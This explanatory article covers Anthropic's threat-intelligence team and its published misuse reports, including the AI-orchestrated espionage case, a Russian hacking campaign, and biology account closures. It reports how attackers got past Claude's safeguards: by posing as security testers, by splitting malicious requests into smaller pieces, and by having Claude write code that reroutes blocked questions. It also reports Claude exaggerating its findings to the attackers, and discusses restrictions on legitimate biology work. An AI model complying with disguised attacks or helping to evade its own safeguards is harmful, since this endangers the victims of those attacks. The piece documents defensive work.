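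The same platforms had a second failure. In April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and were using models outside their assigned work. This access had been possible for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not get the model's weights or any customer data.

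It is unclear how much of the blame belongs to the Safeguards team, because The Next Web does not identify who created the setting or who should have noticed it. Rao may still have been in charge when the gap opened, but Orr led the team for most of the eleven months.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for revealing alarming things that it did not have to disclose, and said he would have expected mistakes at least as bad. He also noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not, and he thought it should next time.

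## Threat intelligence: Jacob Klein and the published misuse reports

Classifiers and enforcement analysts handle most misuse in bulk. Jacob Klein's threat intelligence team, part of Safeguards, takes on the more serious cases, including ones the automated systems miss.

Klein built Coinbase's trust and safety organisation. He also worked at Google as a strategic threat intelligence manager, where he advised senior leaders on risks and designed the company's approach to countering violent extremism. According to RSA Conference, his team at Anthropic also attacks the company's own safeguards to find new ways around them.

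### How an investigation runs

An investigation often starts with a signal from a classifier or from a tool that looks for patterns across many conversations, and sometimes with a tip from outside Anthropic. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, tipped off Anthropic about a propagandist in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI passed on a lead about fake grassroots politics in Kenya. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the longest of Anthropic's four threat reports, covers both cases.

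The investigators then look for other accounts that belong to the same operation. In one case they connected about 70 supposedly independent news sites to a single Claude account, partly because the sites shared hosting. Several had also published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other.

Next they try to work out who is responsible. Some users reveal this themselves. Iranian propagandists hid their location with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, but named their employers while talking to Claude. In harder cases, Anthropic states how confident it is. It had high confidence that officials of the United Arab Emirates were behind one influence campaign, but low confidence that a man recruiting informants among Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security.

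Anthropic bans accounts as it finds them, without waiting for the investigation to end. It uses what it learns to build new detection methods and, where appropriate, shares information with authorities, victims and other companies. For example, it gave Apple and Google details of a network of fraudulent dating apps.

Anthropic often sees an operation before anyone else because people use Claude to plan it and write its material. Basu (2026) wrote in the Axios article *Anthropic report* that the leading AI companies are becoming "unlikely intelligence agencies".

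Anthropic labels each group it tracks with GTG, for *Generative Threat Group*, and a number. It judges uplift by speed, scale and depth, which roughly mean how much faster a group works with AI, how many more targets it can handle, and how much further it gets with each. This is an informed judgement, since nobody can observe the same group doing the same work without AI.

### The first two reports

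Anthropic published its first report, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude*, in April 2025. The main case was a business that ran more than 100 fake social media accounts for political clients in several countries. Claude wrote comments for the accounts and decided when each one should like, share or ignore other people's posts. The fake accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, though nothing went viral.

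The other three cases involved leaked passwords for security cameras, a job scam in Eastern Europe and a novice who wrote malware. Anthropic could not confirm that any of these had succeeded, but it cited the report when it added rules on hacking and malware to its usage policy that September.

Anthropic's August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report* describes more serious crimes. A criminal labelled GTG-2002 used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, and demanded from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Claude helped choose what to steal and analysed victims' finances to work out how much to demand.

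The same report covered North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at American companies, earning money for their government in breach of sanctions. Before today's AI models, the scheme required years of training. Some of these workers could not write basic code or professional English without help, according to Anthropic's (2025) summary of the report. Anthropic found the accounts through public reporting and information from private partners, so its own systems apparently did not catch them first. In a third case, someone who depended on Claude to write working ransomware sold it for $400 to $1,200.

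### The November 2025 espionage case

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group that was using Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and attributed it, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002.

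Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) became the best known of the reports because the human operators did so little. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. The attackers had told Claude they were security professionals testing a client's defences.

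The 80% to 90% figure is Claude's share of the work, and some of that work was poor. Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic also exaggerated the rate of requests. Its summary claimed "thousands of requests per second", but the day after publication it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

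Security specialists complained that the report gave them little to use or check. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, told CyberScoop that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things" and that the report contained no *indicators of compromise*. These are traces of an attack, such as the tools or computers the attackers used. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an article by academics, explains that other organisations can search for these traces to find out whether the same group has attacked them. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

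Beaumont was right about the tools, but Anthropic had already written that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source software and that the automation was new. The missing indicators are a bigger problem. Anthropic said it had notified the authorities and, where appropriate, the affected organisations, but that did not help any victims it had failed to identify.

Readers also can't check the attribution to China from the report, because Anthropic stated its confidence without giving the evidence. The commentator Arnaud Bertrand made this point by asking Claude to read the paper, and Claude found no evidence for the claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. The attribution could still be correct, and Anthropic may have had good reasons to keep its evidence private.

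Anthropic does not seem to have answered these critics directly, but its next report included indicators for many cases and more of the reasoning behind its attributions.

### September 2026: seven kinds of harm

The fourth report came out on 10 September 2026 and covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All but one, a distillation case, involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more powerful Fable and Mythos classes. The table gives one case from each of the seven areas.

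| Area | Example | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | A lone activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks | 42 targets, with access to at least 14 |
| Influence operations | A French advertising agency ran fake local news sites, apparently for paying clients | 8,913 articles, most with little sign of real readers |
| Surveillance | A consultant built a phone monitoring system for Mali's intelligence service | About 25 million SIM cards |
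| Scams and fraud | A Chinese studio filled its dating apps with AI characters posing as people | At least 25,000 users in two weeks |
| Biological misuse | A platform gave virologists covert access to Claude | Dozens of researchers |
| Conventional weapons | A cell in northern Yemen developed guidance software for rockets and missiles | Three weapons programmes and one test firing, which apparently failed |
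| Distillation | Alibaba collected Claude's reasoning to train its own models | More than 151 million exchanges in about three months |

The last row bears on Orr's argument that many of Anthropic's rivals would slow down if the leading companies paused. Anthropic attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, so copying does happen on a very large scale. But the number of exchanges does not show how much of a rival's progress depends on them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these accusations. Beijing has rejected similar claims by US intelligence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

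### A Russian espionage campaign

One of the most serious hacking cases involved GTG-20006, a group that spied mainly on Ukraine and its European supporters. Anthropic identified more than 20 targets, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and arms companies. The true number must be higher, since the group also scanned the systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations.

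The group was particularly interested in drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone parts. It also stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it, which revealed the suppliers and an unannounced product. It targeted individuals by compromising at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and by taking over WhatsApp accounts, including those of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

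Some victims had no obvious link to the war. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records, and registry data on over half a million companies, from a government technology authority in North Africa.

People chose the targets and adjusted the AI's instructions. The AI did most of the rest, from researching targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, and some of its tasks ran on a schedule with nobody present. It also checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until they no longer did. Defenders normally gain time when they learn to recognise an attacker's tools, because the attacker has to build new ones. Anthropic thinks a capable group could now, "at least in theory", rebuild its tools faster than defenders can respond.

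Anthropic said its attribution was consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to Russian intelligence. *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (Vicens and Baptista, Reuters, 2026) described the campaign more cautiously as "suspected Russia-linked". Microsoft had published its own findings on the hotel Wi-Fi method in July, which gives Anthropic's account of the attacks some outside support.

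### Klein on state surveillance

Klein made a similar point about labour to Axios, saying that AI was making state spying cheaper and more efficient but had not fundamentally changed whom governments target. "They're effectively automating parts of the job within the intel apparatus," he said. An office in China that monitors religious groups once needed many teams of analysts. With an AI assistant, a single office now produces thousands of investigations a month.

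He acknowledged the limits of bans in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), saying that some users had moved to open-source models after Anthropic's safeguards got in their way. Anthropic banned the consultant in Mali, but the government still installed his system because it ran on other models on local computers.

### Biology: closing accounts without proof of intent

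The five biology cases were harder to judge. Klein told The New York Times in September 2026 that nobody announces a plan to kill everybody "in a comic book kind of way". One case involved a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. He said Anthropic did not know whether anyone meant to turn the virus into a weapon, but was concerned that a military institute would do the work.

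Anthropic's classifier blocked every request it saw for help with that application. In the second case, a researcher planned experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. The classifiers kept this work off the stronger models, and Anthropic judged that the weaker ones had given mostly clerical help.

The other three cases got through the classifier. A reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the research aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two more researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes. The classifier let most of this work through because Anthropic had designed it mainly to stop novices making known weapons of mass destruction.

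Anthropic closed the accounts but did not claim any of the scientists meant harm. It argues that intent is a poor test, because a skilled weapon-maker would hide it and researchers may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A missed weapons programme could also cause a catastrophe, whereas a scientist who loses an account can usually carry on without Claude.

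Bans still hinder useful research. Chikungunya has no licensed treatment, and studying dangerous mutations can help people recognise a coming pandemic. In a 30-day sweep of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A ban can also achieve little. The operator of the chikungunya platform was back within days and changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator had presented the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

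Anthropic had good reason to close these accounts, because the users had evaded its regional restrictions and many had concealed who they were. A virologist who works openly in a country where Claude is available has done neither, yet Claude Fable 5 restricts a wide range of biology questions for her too. Anthropic's answer is to give trusted users fuller access after checking who they are and where they work. This should suit universities better than independent scientists, who have no institution to vouch for them.

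Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, objected that the public was relying on AI companies to block weapons of mass destruction "voluntarily", Common Dreams reported. The chikungunya case supports his objection, because Anthropic's refusal was of limited use when another company's model would answer.

### Which cases Anthropic publishes, and what they leave out

Anthropic chooses which cases to publish. In 2025 it called its first examples representative of broader patterns, but in September 2026 it said its cases were not typical and were the "most notable and novel" it had found. The published cases therefore cannot show how common each kind of misuse is. They also favour Anthropic's successes, since it can only write about operations it has caught.

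The company has other reasons to care how the reports look. It was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and the September report appeared two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over safety, as WDBO (2026) noted. The resignation is unlikely to have prompted the report, which covers eight months of work. Anthropic did include at least one embarrassing fact, that Claude had helped Chinese security officials monitor dissidents over many sessions without any intervention.

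Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much misuse it fails to detect, and the company has not published an estimate. The tips from outsiders show that its systems miss some operations, at least for a time. Its safeguards can also be inconsistent. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian malware developer, but did less well when he split the work into smaller pieces.

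Anthropic has even more difficulty establishing what happens outside Claude. It can see someone write propaganda or software, but it usually needs other evidence to learn whether the work had any effect. In one Malaysian case, the only evidence for millions of views was the operator's own dashboard.

Anthropic has agreed not to keep some business customers' conversations, and the chikungunya platform used a service with this arrangement to hide its content. In early September 2026 Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which adds automated monitoring for misuse while still storing no data, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*. It is not yet publicly known whether this catches more of such misuse. In early December the September report was still the latest threat report on Anthropic's *Security* news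 page.
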